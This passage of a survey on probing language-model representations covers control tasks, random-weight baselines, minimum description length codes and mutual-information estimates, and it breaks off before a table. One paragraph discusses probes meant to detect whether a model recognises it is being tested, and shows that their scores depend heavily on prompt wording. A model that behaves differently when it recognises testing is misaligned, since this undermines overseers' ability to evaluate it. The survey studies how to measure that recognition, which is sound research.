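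Context never matters in Hewitt and Liang's control task, partly by design, because they wanted a task that only memorising could solve. But a probe might also learn from its labels how to combine a word with its context, for example that "love" is probably a noun after "blind", and the control task can't measure that kind of learning.

The other complaint is that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. Speakers have to memorise thousands of words, and the most selective probe is bad at memorising. But what a probe memorises from its labels is not evidence about the model. The complaint is stronger if pretraining stored facts about individual words without a common format, because a highly selective probe could miss them.

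Pimentel and colleagues also draw the opposite conclusion from the "Systems" errors. More complex probes make fewer errors overall, so they see such mistakes as a reason to look for a better probe. They agree that probing needs controls, and propose control functions, which simplify the representation without changing the labels.

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) questioned whether control accuracy measures the probe at all. They built a part-of-speech control task for GPT-2 and ran it on the trained model and on a copy with random weights. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it would be about the same on both. But a multilayer probe scored 69.6% on the trained model and 45.7% on the random one, and a linear probe scored 48.8% and 35.8%. Prompting, which here meant training a prefix that steers the model itself to output the label, scored 74.5% and 7.7%.

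The two controls therefore lead to opposite conclusions about how much prompting learns by itself. Prompting had the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the trained model, which suggests that it learns a lot. But on the random model it reached only 13.1% on real tags, barely more than the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns almost nothing.

These results don't contradict the part of Hewitt and Liang's reasoning that says no representation can contain labels drawn at random after it was created. But the probe has to recognise each word before it can recall the label, and some representations make that easier than others. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and the representation, as Hewitt and Liang themselves assumed when they compared ELMo's layers.

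Random weights also don't always have the same effect. They made random tags easier to learn in Hewitt and Liang's recurrent layer and harder to learn in GPT-2. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. GPT-2 has 12 layers of a different design, Li and colleagues made only one pass over the training data, and Hewitt and Liang's untrained layer received word vectors from a trained model. A random baseline is therefore informative only about networks of the same design, probed in the same way.

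### Changing what a program means

Random labels don't help test whether a probe has learned to work something out step by step. Jin and Rinard (2023) faced this problem in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, which studies programs that steer a robot around a grid. The language has five operations: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 500,000 random programs. Five pairs of grids preceded each program, showing the world before and after it ran. The training text never included the grid partway through a program.

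By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids. Jin and Rinard then trained probes to predict, from its internal states as it wrote, the robot's position and direction after each operation and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. Each probe's score was the cube root of the product of its three accuracies. A linear probe scored 63.2, and a probe with two hidden layers scored 82.3.

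The model might track the robot, or its states might contain only the starting grids and a list of the operations so far. In the second case, the probe, trained on correct robot positions, might have learned to run the program itself. Giving every robot state a random label would not distinguish these possibilities, because the labels would no longer follow systematically from the operations, and a probe that had learned to run programs would fail too.

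Jin and Rinard instead changed what the operations mean. They kept the programs and the model's states the same, ran the programs again under the new meanings, and trained a new probe to read the new robot positions from the original states. If the states contain only a list of operations, the new probe should do as well as the original one, since it has the same list and an equally regular set of meanings to learn. If the states describe the robot under the original meanings, the new positions should be harder to read from them.

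In the "flip" version, left and right turns swap meanings. The "adversarial" version changes every operation. Move means turn left, turn right means move, turn left means turn right, and the two marker operations become turns. Suppose the robot faces north and the program is move, turn right, move. Under the original meanings, it ends up one square north and one east, facing east. Under the flip, it ends up one north and one west, facing west. Under the adversarial meanings, it turns left, moves one square west and turns left again, ending up facing south.

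| Probe | Original meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse with the new meanings, including when it had to predict the robot's state one or two operations ahead, before the model had written those operations. Early in training there was no such gap. At one point the model answered every request with nine pick-up operations, and probes scored well because there was so little to learn. They scored equally well with the new meanings, so under the control their accuracy was correctly not credited to the model.

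The size of the gap is harder to interpret. The adversarial meanings may be inherently more difficult, because the marker operations now turn the robot instead of leaving it where it was. The flip doesn't have this problem, since a mirror image of a program is as easy to run as the original. But a capable probe can read the robot's true state and reflect it, which would explain why the gap shrinks to 1.7 points when the probe has two hidden layers. The linear probe's gap of 5.9 points under the flip is probably the best evidence that the model's states contain more than a list of operations. Jin and Rinard also found that this gap grew as the model got better at writing correct programs.

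### Test items that a probe can memorise

Memorising training items helps a probe on the test set only if the test set repeats them. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 edge probing datasets and found that many test items repeat training items. If "Google" is labelled as an organisation in both the training and test sets, a probe can get it right from the word alone. They removed such items and compared BERT with a copy with random weights.

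The next table shows some of their results for probes with one hidden layer. The accuracies on all items are calculated from the percentage drops they report.

| Dataset | Items a probe could memorise | BERT, all items | Random, all items | BERT, remaining items | Random, remaining items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97% | 97.1 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 48.8 |
| Entities (OntoNotes) | 71% | 89.3 | 59.7 | 84.6 | 38.5 |
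| Dependency labels (Penn Treebank) | 62% | 93.1 | 65.2 | 86.9 | 44.1 |
| Whether two words are linked (Penn Treebank) | 68% | 90.1 | 82.2 | 86.7 | 80.1 |
| Semantic roles (OntoNotes) | 32% | 84.6 | 59.8 | 80.3 | 51.1 |
| Relations | 3% | 65.5 | 26.1 | 65.0 | 26.0 |
| Difficult pronouns | 29% | 60.4 | 50.2 | 59.9 | 49.7 |

Removing the repeated items widened the gap between BERT and its random copy from 14 points to 35 on part of speech, and by about 15 points on entities and dependency labels. It made almost no difference on links between words, relations and difficult pronouns. The repetition therefore hid part of BERT's advantage in some datasets, though BERT was already well ahead on most of them.

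The part-of-speech result depends on a small and unusual set of test items, the 1,600 or so of 56,684 that remain after the memorisable ones are excluded. Ray Choudhury and Kalra define a memorisable item as one that had only one label in training. The 97% of items counted as memorisable can't all fit that definition, since more than half of the words in English text can take several tags. The count probably includes words that had the right label among others. If so, many of the remaining items are words that the probe never saw in training. BERT may have seen them in pretraining and learned to give them vectors like those of similar words, which a random network can't do.

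When probes scored similarly on trained and random networks, other researchers counted the bits needed to encode the labels. Ray Choudhury and Kalra argue that better test data can make this unnecessary, at least for large datasets. They don't offer an automatic way to find biases in new datasets, and they limit their conclusions to the 17 datasets they studied.

### Controls in studies from 2026

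A probe can also memorise things other than word types. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, asked whether language models represent how well a writer knows a foreign language. They collected 6,049 learner texts in seven languages from nine sources, each labelled with a level on the standard European scale from A1 to C2. They trained five kinds of probe on seven models and scored the probes by their agreement with those levels, where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and large errors lower the score more than small ones.

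When training and test texts came from the same nine sources, the probes averaged 0.587, and a baseline that used only text length, sentence length and word length scored 0.446. When the researchers held out a whole source for testing, the probes fell to 0.379 and the baseline to 0.336, which cut the probes' lead from 0.141 to 0.043.

The uneven spread of levels across sources helps explain this failure. Of the 806 Italian texts, 775 are at level A2 or B1, while in one of the English sources, 487 of the 488 texts are at B1 or above. A probe can therefore predict the level fairly well by identifying the source from the language or topic. Linear probes failed too, so using a simpler probe did not prevent this. The models may still have some general representation of proficiency, since holding out a source often also meant testing on a new language and on different raters' judgements.

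A similar problem affects probes for benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include a test's questions. One recent method trains a probe to separate suspect questions from questions the model can't have seen, on the theory that the model's states differ for familiar text. But the two sets may also differ in topic, style or date, and the probe can learn to separate them by any of these differences instead.

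*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) includes several controls against this. One runs the whole procedure with random labels, so any success would reveal a mistake in the procedure. Another gives the same kind of probe only surface features, such as length and short strings of letters. Subtracting that baseline as a correction failed badly in simulations without contamination. False reports of contamination rose from 3% of the time with 96 surface features to 99% with 1,200, because the baseline probe made worse use of the larger set and left more accuracy unexplained.

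Braun therefore looked at how accuracy changes from layer to layer, and compared it with a placebo. The placebo splits the unseen questions into two groups that differ on the surface, so a probe that separates them isn't detecting familiarity. Braun also shuffled the labels many times, refitting the probe each time, to see what differences arise by chance. On real models, one result looked significant (p = 0.0075), but the placebo correction varied considerably with how the questions were split, and accounting for that variation raised the p-value to 0.0745. No audit found contamination, even in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions once or twice, so a negative result from this method is weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

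Probes built without training a classifier also need controls. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes for whether a model can tell that it is being tested. Researchers build these by subtracting the average vector for ordinary prompts from the average for prompts that announce a test, much as Li and Kim did for grammaticality. Noël tried 36 pairs of wordings on four models of different sizes. Depending on the wording, the correlation between the probe's score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. The examples used for scoring were also easy to tell apart by surface features, because one group was artificial multiple-choice questions and the other was real user requests. A direction that contained no information about testing still recovered a substantial part of the published scores.

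## Counting the bits needed to describe the labels

Control tasks and random networks each require a second experiment, and the researcher then has to interpret the difference between two accuracies. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a single score that accounts for how much the probe learns from its labels. The score is the codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. It comes from an older principle in statistics, minimum description length, which favours the model that gives the shortest total description, counting both the model itself and the data described with it.

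### Alice, Bob and the labels

Suppose Alice has n representations and their labels, while Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. The researcher only calculates how long the message would be.

If there are K possible labels and Alice knows nothing about which are likely, each label costs log₂ K bits. This is the uniform code. Hewitt and Liang's training sentences contain 950,028 words with 45 possible tags, so the uniform code takes 5.49 bits per tag and 5,095 kbits in total. (One kbit is 1,024 bits here.)

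Now suppose that Alice and Bob have the same trained probe. They can use its probabilities to shorten the message by giving likely labels shorter codewords. Bob can tell where one codeword ends and the next begins only if no codeword is the start of another. If 0 is a codeword, it uses up the half of all bit strings that begin with 0. The codeword 10 uses up a quarter, and a codeword of ℓ bits uses up a share of 2^−ℓ. These shares can't overlap, so they add up to at most 1. The probabilities of the possible labels also add up to 1, so a label with probability p can have a share of about p, which means a codeword of about −log₂ p bits.

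Codewords have whole numbers of bits, but Alice can avoid rounding each one by encoding all the labels as a single message. If the probe treats the labels as independent, the probability of the whole message is the product of the individual probabilities, and its length is

−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ)

with at most one extra bit for the entire dataset. Here xᵢ is a representation and yᵢ its label. The sum is n times the cross-entropy that training reduces.

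### Why the probe has a cost

Bob has no labels, so he can't train the probe himself. If we didn't count the bits needed to send him the probe, Alice could use one that had memorised every label and gave each one a probability of 1. Sending the labels would then take no bits, even if they were random.

The obvious remedy is to send the probe's weights first, but at the usual 32 bits per weight this takes far too many bits. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, calculated that a network with a million weights would take 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as the uniform code needs to send the labels of a standard set of 50,000 images. Voita and Titov's default probe has two hidden layers of 1,000 values and about two million weights. Sending these would take about 13 times as many bits as sending the part-of-speech tags without any probe. Voita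 and Titov instead used two methods that need fewer bits, both of which Blier and Ollivier had tested on images.

### The variational code

Most weights don't need 32 bits of precision. In the variational code, Alice and Bob first agree on a prior α, a probability distribution over the weights θ that the probe might have. Training then produces a second distribution, β, which is narrow for weights that need precise values and wide for the others. The codelength is

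KL(β‖α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ)]

The first part is the number of bits needed to describe the weights. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log₂ β(θ) − log₂ α(θ) over probes drawn from β. The second part is the number of bits needed to describe the labels, averaged over the same probes.

Suppose a weight has 1,024 possible values, all equally likely under the prior, and 256 of them predict the labels equally well. Sending an exact value takes 10 bits, but Alice can choose any of the 256, so her choice can carry 8 bits of another message she wants to send. Once Bob has the labels, he can work out β himself, see which of the 256 values Alice chose and read those 8 bits. The weight therefore adds only 10 − 8 = 2 bits, which equals the KL term, log₂(1,024/256). A weight that can take any value without affecting the predictions adds 0 bits.

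Voita and Titov used a version of this code with a prior that favors removing whole neurons, so the number left after training also indicates how large a probe the task needs. For ELMo's first layer, the probe for real part-of-speech tags kept 55 and 35 neurons in its two hidden layers, while the probe for control tags kept 272 and 260.

### The online code

In the online code, Alice and Bob first agree on the probe's design, random starting weights and training procedure. Both then get exactly the same probe from the same labels, so Alice never sends any weights. They work through the labels in blocks.

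1. Alice sends the first block of labels with the uniform code.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on that block.
3. Alice encodes the next block with her probe, and Bob decodes it with his identical copy.
4. They both retrain on all the labels sent so far, and repeat until Bob has every label.

If the blocks end at labels t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S = n, the codelength is

t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁)

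where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1 and θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. Voita and Titov's first block contained 0.1% of the labels, and each later block roughly doubled the number sent.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels, each one of four kinds, which take 2,000 bits to describe with the uniform code. The table compares the real labels, for which the representation has a clear structure, with a control task on the same representation.

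| Labels | Real task, bits per label | Real task, total | Control task, bits per label | Control task, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 2 | 200 | 2 | 200 |
| 101 to 300 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.8 | 360 |
| 301 to 1,000 | 0.2 | 140 | 1.0 | 700 |
| All | | 440 | | 1,260 |

After 100 labels, the probe for the real task has learned most of the pattern. The probe for the control task improves slowly because it can predict labels only for words it has trained on. Alice encodes each label before any probe trains on it, so memorising a label saves bits only when the same word appears again.

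The bits spent on the early labels include those needed to describe the probe. Once Bob has all the labels, he can train the same final probe as Alice, so the message has in effect given him both. If that final probe could encode the 1,000 real labels in 100 bits, the other 340 bits would be those used to learn it. Blier and Ollivier interpret the difference in this way, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the claim. On average, the difference is at least the number of bits needed to describe the trained weights, given the range of weights that the same procedure could have produced from other labels. The proof relies on a condition that fails when a network fits the labels poorly, or memorises them so completely that its weights almost identify them. A probe on a control task may memorise its labels to that extent. The difference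 can also greatly overestimate the bits needed to describe the probe. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) reports that it is typically several times the estimate from a more efficient code.

The online code can detect differences that disappear by the end of training. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, made images by superimposing a red, a green and a blue handwritten digit, and labelled each image with the red digit. After 100,000 examples, the network given only the red digit did no better on new images than those given two or all three digits. But its codelength was about 430 bits shorter, mainly because the others did worse over the first 2,000 examples, before they had learned to ignore the irrelevant colours.

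### Real and control tags in ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with their default probe. In the table, layer 0 is ELMo's context-free word vectors, and codelengths are in kbits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Online code, real | Online code, control | Variational code, real | Variational code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 | 163 | 267 |
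| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 | 103 | 612 |

On layer 1, accuracies for the real and control tags are less than 6 points apart, but the control tags take more than five times as many bits (0.56 per tag, against 0.10 for real tags). On layer 0, accuracy is higher for the control tags. This makes sense because only the real tags depend on context, and layer 0 has no information about context. The control tags still take more bits there, because the probe needs many more examples to learn thousands of arbitrary tags than to learn which kinds of words are nouns.

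Some of this gap would appear with any representation. If a text has 40,000 word types and the random tags have an entropy of 4 bits, a list of one tag per type takes about 160,000 bits, and no representation created before the tags were assigned can shorten it. The long control codes therefore show that codelength includes the bits needed to memorise the labels, but they are little evidence about ELMo. Control tags can still be compressed because words repeat. On layer 1, their online code is about a tenth as long as the uniform code. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which used the online code to probe a time-series forecasting model, proposes that a selective probe should fail to compress the control labels at all. That standard would be too strict for random tags on word types.

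Codelength also doesn't settle which of ELMo's layers better represents parts of speech. Real tags take fewer bits on layer 1 than on layer 2, while Hewitt and Liang found higher selectivity on layer 2. Unlike high selectivity, a short code can come from any regularity that a probe learns quickly, including those specific to individual words. The context-free vectors alone shorten the code from 5,095 kbits to 173, so most of the reduction on real tags doesn't require context.

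### Random layers

In a second experiment, Voita and Titov used seven of the edge probing tasks to compare ELMo with a copy that had the same context-free vectors but random weights in the layers above. The table gives online codelengths in kbits for the context-free vectors and the first layer above them. The part-of-speech dataset is larger than the one in the previous experiment.

| Task | Context-free | Random | Trained | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, trained |
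|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| Constituents | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 | 77.6 | 86.4 |
| Dependencies | 175 | 106 | 74 | 90.3 | 94.0 |
| Entities | 40 | 35 | 27 | 93.5 | 95.0 |
| Semantic roles | 381 | 365 | 212 | 84.4 | 91.9 |
| Coreference | 60 | 65 | 51 | 90.7 | 92.9 |
| Relations | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 | 69.1 | 75.2 |

Describing the labels takes between 27% and 90% more bits with the random layer than with the trained one. Accuracy shows this difference about as clearly if one counts errors, although Voita and Titov present it as one that accuracy fails to show. On part of speech, the probes' error rate is 4.3% with the random layer and 2.2% with the trained one, so errors nearly double while the codelength rises by 53%. Using codelength instead of accuracy matters more on control tasks, where probes can be more accurate on the random labels than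 on the real ones.

Voita and Titov also conclude that context helps the random model at most half as much as the trained one. In the first layer, this is roughly true of compression (the uniform codelength divided by the actual one), but not of the number of bits saved. On dependencies, the random layer saves 69 kbits compared with the context-free vectors, and the trained layer saves 101. In one case, the random model did better than the trained one. With the variational code, coreference labels took 54.3 kbits on the random model's second layer and 56.8 on ELMo's.

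### How stable the scores are

Hewitt and Liang had to search for probe settings that gave high selectivity. Voita and Titov argue that codelength makes this search unnecessary. They tested ten probes with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 values. On layer 0, eight of the ten probes were more accurate on the control tags than on the real tags, but the real tags had the shorter code with all ten. Online codelengths for the real tags ranged from 163 to 173 kbits on layer 0, from 87 to 96 on layer 1 and from 107 to 116 on layer 2, so the layers came in the same order with every probe.

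The online codelength for the control tags varied much more across probes, from 477 to 790 kbits on layer 1. It was longest for the narrowest probes, which are bad at memorising. The ratio between control and real codelengths therefore still depends on the probe. All ten probes had hidden layers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a linear probe would give similar results.

Changing the random seed affected codelength less than accuracy. With one seed, accuracy was higher on layer 1 (97.48% vs. 97.31%), but with another it was higher on layer 2 (97.48% vs. 97.38%). The codelengths of the two layers stayed well apart across all five seeds.

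The two codes also gave similar results, which is reassuring because they account for the probe in different ways. Their results had differed widely in Blier and Ollivier's experiments on images, where the best variational code for one set of handwritten digits took 22.2 kbits and the best online code took 4.1 kbits. Voita and Titov suggest that the particular variational method caused the gap. Blier and Ollivier list several possible causes, including a family of distributions β that was too simple, but they doubt that the prior mattered much because they had tried several priors.

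In principle, though, the prior matters a lot. In the single-weight example, a prior that allowed only the 256 good values would have reduced the number of bits needed from 2 to 0, and one that allowed 4,096 values would have raised it to 4. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) points out that a researcher can always choose a prior that favours certain probes, even ones that nobody would call simple. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2021) uses a closely related Bayesian score but lets each representation have the probe and prior that suit it best.

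The online code has no explicit prior, but its length depends on how the probe learns. A large network may overfit the first few blocks so badly that it uses more bits than the uniform code, and it then needs many more examples to make up the difference. In one of Blier and Ollivier's experiments, new labels took fewer bits than under the uniform code after 1,000 images, but the running total fell below the uniform code's only after 5,000. The training procedure also affects the length. Bornschein and colleagues obtained much shorter codes than earlier studies on the same image datasets, partly by training continuously and replaying old examples instead of retraining from scratch for every block. The order of the examples matters too, so Donoway and colleagues recommend using the same order in every experiment or averaging over several.

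### When more labels change the ranking

Online codelength also depends on dataset size, so changing the size can reverse the ranking of two representations. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) gives a constructed example. Each input is a string of d bits, and the label is 1 if a secret subset of those bits contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. One representation is the label, flipped at random some of the time, and the other is the original string.

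Suppose the first representation, the noisy label, is wrong 10% of the time and d is 1,000. A probe can use the noisy label almost immediately, but each new label will still take about 0.47 bits to encode. With the original string, the probe can't predict labels better than chance until it has seen enough examples to work out the secret subset, which takes about 1,000 if it solves the problem as a system of equations. Until then, each label takes 1 bit to encode, and afterwards almost none. The noisy label gives the shorter code for datasets of up to about 2,100 examples, and the original string does for larger ones.

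Whitney and colleagues found a similar reversal in ELMo, using Voita and Titov's part-of-speech setup. With 461 labelled words, the context-free layer had the shortest code, 12% shorter than layer 1's. With 474,838 words, its code was 76% longer than layer 1's. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) compares languages by compression, the uniform codelength divided by the actual one, but this ratio also depends on the number of labels. In the earlier example with 1,000 labels, compression on the real task is 2,000/440, or about 4.5. If another 1,000 labels take 0.2 bits each, it rises to 4,000/640, or about 6.3, although the representation is the same.

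Whitney and colleagues explain this with a curve that plots the probe's loss on new examples, meaning the average number of bits needed to encode a new label, against the number of training examples. The online codelength is roughly the area under this curve up to the size of the dataset. If some uncertainty about the labels always remains, this area grows without limit as the dataset grows. Whitney and colleagues instead ask the researcher to choose a target loss ε that counts as solving the task, and propose two measures of what it takes to reach it.

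Surplus description length is the area between the curve and the target:

Σ max(0, L(i) − ε)

where L(i) is the expected loss after training on i examples. Sample complexity is simply the smallest number of training examples with which the probe reaches the target.

With a target of 0.3 bits per label in the earlier example, the first 100 real labels each take 1.7 bits more than the target and the next 200 each take 0.2 more, for a surplus of 170 + 40 = 210 bits. The last 700 are below the target and add nothing, so the surplus stays at 210 bits however many labels follow, as long as the loss doesn't rise above the target again. The sample complexity is 300 labels. On the control task, the surplus is 170 + 300 + 490 = 960 bits after 1,000 labels, and the probe still hasn't reached the target. The final surplus is therefore at least 960 bits, and the sample complexity is over 1,000 labels.

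Whitney and colleagues regard such lower bounds as an advantage because they keep researchers from choosing a representation too early. With 461 words, none of ELMo's layers reached the target of 0.1, so the new measures didn't show which layer was best. With 474,838 words available, layer 1 reached the target after about 238,000, layer 2 reached it only with the full set, and the context-free layer never reached it.

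The new measures require choosing a target loss instead of a dataset size, and that choice can also change the ranking. In the constructed example, a probe on the noisy label reaches a target of 0.5 bits almost at once but never reaches 0.1, so the original string ranks higher at the lower target. The choice is now explicit, which is an advantage. An engineer may know what accuracy a product needs, and for research Whitney and colleagues suggest using the loss of a large model trained on the raw data. A target is harder to justify when the question is what pretraining taught a model, since no particular loss marks the point at which a model "knows" parts of speech. The results also still depend on the type of probe and how it learns. Donoway and colleagues add that a good estimate may need more data than researchers have. Their own measure, excess description length, uses the loss that the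 final model reaches instead of a target.

### How many labels a comparison needs

Even with a fixed score, a difference between two representations may be an accident of the sample. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, propose a way to estimate how many training examples a comparison needs. The researcher first runs both probes on a small pilot dataset and notes the difference in accuracy. A result from learning theory limits how far a trained probe is likely to be from the best possible probe of its kind, and Zhu and colleagues look for the dataset size that brings this limit down to half the observed difference:

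n = 2 ln(2|F|/δ) / (half the difference)²

Here |F| is the number of different probes that training could produce, and δ is the accepted risk that the limit fails, set to one in a hundred million. Because of the square, a difference half as large requires four times as many examples.

One test of the formula compared BERT with a copy damaged by brief training on scrambled text. The task was to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. From a pilot difference of 13 points, the formula gave a recommendation of about 22,000 training examples, but about 1,000 were enough to detect the difference at least 80% of the time. Another test compared BERT with a set of context-free vectors on verb tense. There, 16,384 examples were enough, while the recommendations ranged from 158,000 to 4.6 million depending on the pilot.

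The recommendations don't carry the guarantee that the theory is supposed to provide, though they look cautious. For a linear probe with 769 weights, each with 2³² possible values, the paper takes |F| to be 2³² × 769. The weights can vary independently, so the correct number is (2³²)⁷⁶⁹, which raises the first recommendation from about 22,000 to almost 8 million. The experiments on how much data was enough in practice are more useful than the formula.

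Some comparisons stay unclear with any realistic amount of data. Zhu and colleagues could not distinguish a linear probe from a small multilayer one on the swapped-word task even with about 65,000 training examples. They advise repeating the pilot on different samples and, if the results stay this close, suspecting that there is no real difference.

Zhu and colleagues also derive limits for the other scores. Selectivity combines two accuracies, so its margin of error doubles and it needs four times as much data for the same precision. The variational code has the same limit as accuracy. For the online code, the limit grows with the ratio of the dataset's size to the size of its first block, which was 1,000 in Voita and Titov's experiments. This limit is a worst case. Voita and Titov's online codelengths varied little between random seeds, although those runs all used the same sentences.

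## Probing as an estimate of mutual information

Codelength penalizes a probe for whatever it learns from its labels. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues argue against any such penalty and advise researchers to use the probe that predicts best, however complex it is. The same reasoning led them to doubt that probing can reveal anything about a model.

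### Why the best probe gives the best estimate

Researchers often describe probing as a way to find out how much information a representation holds about some property. Pimentel and colleagues take this description literally. Information theory already has a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, called mutual information. For a label T and a representation R, it is

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

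where H(T) is the entropy of the labels. H(T|R) is the entropy that remains, on average, for someone who sees the representation and knows the true probability of every label given that representation.

Nobody knows these true probabilities, so a trained probe has to stand in for them. Its average code length on new examples is

cross-entropy = H(T|R) + KL

The KL divergence here is the average number of bits that the probe wastes because its probabilities differ from the true ones. It can't be negative, so the cross-entropy is never below H(T|R), and subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) never gives more than the mutual information. In the earlier example with an entropy of 1.5 bits, a cross-entropy of 0.2 bits means that the mutual information is at least 1.3 bits. If a larger probe brings the cross-entropy down to 0.1, the mutual information is at least 1.4 bits. Both figures are lower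 bounds, so the higher one is closer to the truth. (With a finite test set, sampling error can push an estimate slightly too high.)

The rule favours the probe that predicts new examples best, which may not be the largest. A large probe that overfits its training data will have a higher cross-entropy on new examples and so give a worse bound.

Pimentel and colleagues call the choice between "the probe learned the task" and "the representation encodes the property" a false dichotomy, because on this view both can be true. Suppose a probe memorises that "hesitantly" is an adverb. This helps with a new sentence only if the word can be identified from the vector. Hewitt and Liang would attribute a correct prediction made this way to the probe's memory. For Pimentel and colleagues, a vector that identifies the word also carries information about its tag, which the probe has learned to extract.

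### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues still want a baseline, since most of the information about a word's tag may come from the word alone. Their baseline relies on the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem by which no function c can add information to its input:

I(T;R) ≥ I(T;c(R))

A control function c deliberately removes information from a representation. The one used here removes context by mapping a vector to its word type, then looking up a fixed vector for that type. The vectors for "love" in "love is blind" and "greed can blind love" therefore become the same vector. This differs from Hewitt and Liang's control task, which changes the labels rather than the representation.

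The gain is the information that the control function removes:

gain = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

The gain is zero or positive by the data-processing inequality. Researchers estimate it by training one probe on the original vectors and another on the fixed ones, then subtracting the first probe's cross-entropy from the second's. For English parts of speech, the cross-entropy was 0.23 bits with BERT's vectors and 0.39 with fixed ones, for an estimated gain of 0.16 bits per word.

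### The equal-information theorem

BERT is a function of the sentence, so the data-processing inequality applies to it too. Pimentel and colleagues use this to prove, in four steps, that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does.

1. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence S alone, so the vectors can't carry more information about the labels than the sentence does: I(T;BERT(S)) ≤ I(T;S).
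2. Assume that no two sentences produce the same vectors. Someone with a complete list of sentences and their vectors could then look up any set of vectors and find the sentence that produced it.
3. This lookup is also a function, so the recovered sentence can't carry more information than the vectors do: I(T;S) ≤ I(T;BERT(S)).
4. Neither quantity is larger than the other, so they are equal.

Nothing in the proof depends on how BERT was trained or how good it is. It works for any network that keeps sentences distinct.

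The theorem also changes the meaning of the gain. If each vector identifies its whole sentence, a perfect probe would measure

gain = I(T;S) − I(T;W)

where W is the word type. This is the amount that the rest of the sentence adds to what the word alone reveals about its label. It is large in a language with many words like "love" and small in one where most words have only one possible tag. The model doesn't appear in the formula at all, so Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe provides insight into language and none into the representations. They go as far as calling the search for syntax in such vectors "nonsensical" under their own definition, because the answer is known in advance.

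The argument depends on the assumption in step 2. Pimentel and colleagues justify it by noting that there are countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to share one. That would be enough if the vectors were drawn at random. But a network computes them, and some of its operations can map different inputs to the same output, so two sentences could in principle get the same vector.

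Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a version of the assumption for transformers that read from left to right. Their proof treats the distance between two texts' final vectors as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. For any two different texts, some choice of weights gives different vectors, so the function can't be zero for all weights. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have zero probability of making the distance zero, and training by gradient descent almost surely doesn't move them to values that do.

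Computers round numbers, which could make the vectors of two different texts identical, so Nikolaou and colleagues also checked for this directly. They compared the final vectors of 100,000 texts in pairs, about 5 billion comparisons, and found no identical pair in any layer of any model they tested.

The proof doesn't cover BERT, which processes text in both directions. It also concerns the vector at the last position. In a left-to-right model, earlier vectors can't reflect later words, so the theorem holds for a sentence's last vector or its full set of vectors, but not for every word's vector separately.

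Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm that recovers a text from its vectors at one layer. At each position in turn, it runs the model on candidate words and keeps the one that reproduces the observed vector. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test texts exactly, in 28 seconds on average. A perfect probe could similarly reconstruct the sentence and then parse it using the probe's own grammar, without relying on any grammatical knowledge in the model.

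Such a probe would do equally well on an untrained network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely keep different inputs distinct at every layer. Pretraining therefore adds no mutual information, so estimating mutual information cannot show what pretraining taught a model.

### Eleven languages

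Pimentel and colleagues nevertheless tried their method on multilingual BERT, using annotated text in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 multilayer probes with random settings and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on held-out data. Their main control function replaced each of BERT's vectors with the word's vector from fastText, a method that learns one vector per word type from raw text. The table gives the remaining uncertainty in bits per label. The percentages are shares of H(T), which was 2.7 to 3.6 bits for parts of speech and 3.6 to 4.5 bits for dependency labels.

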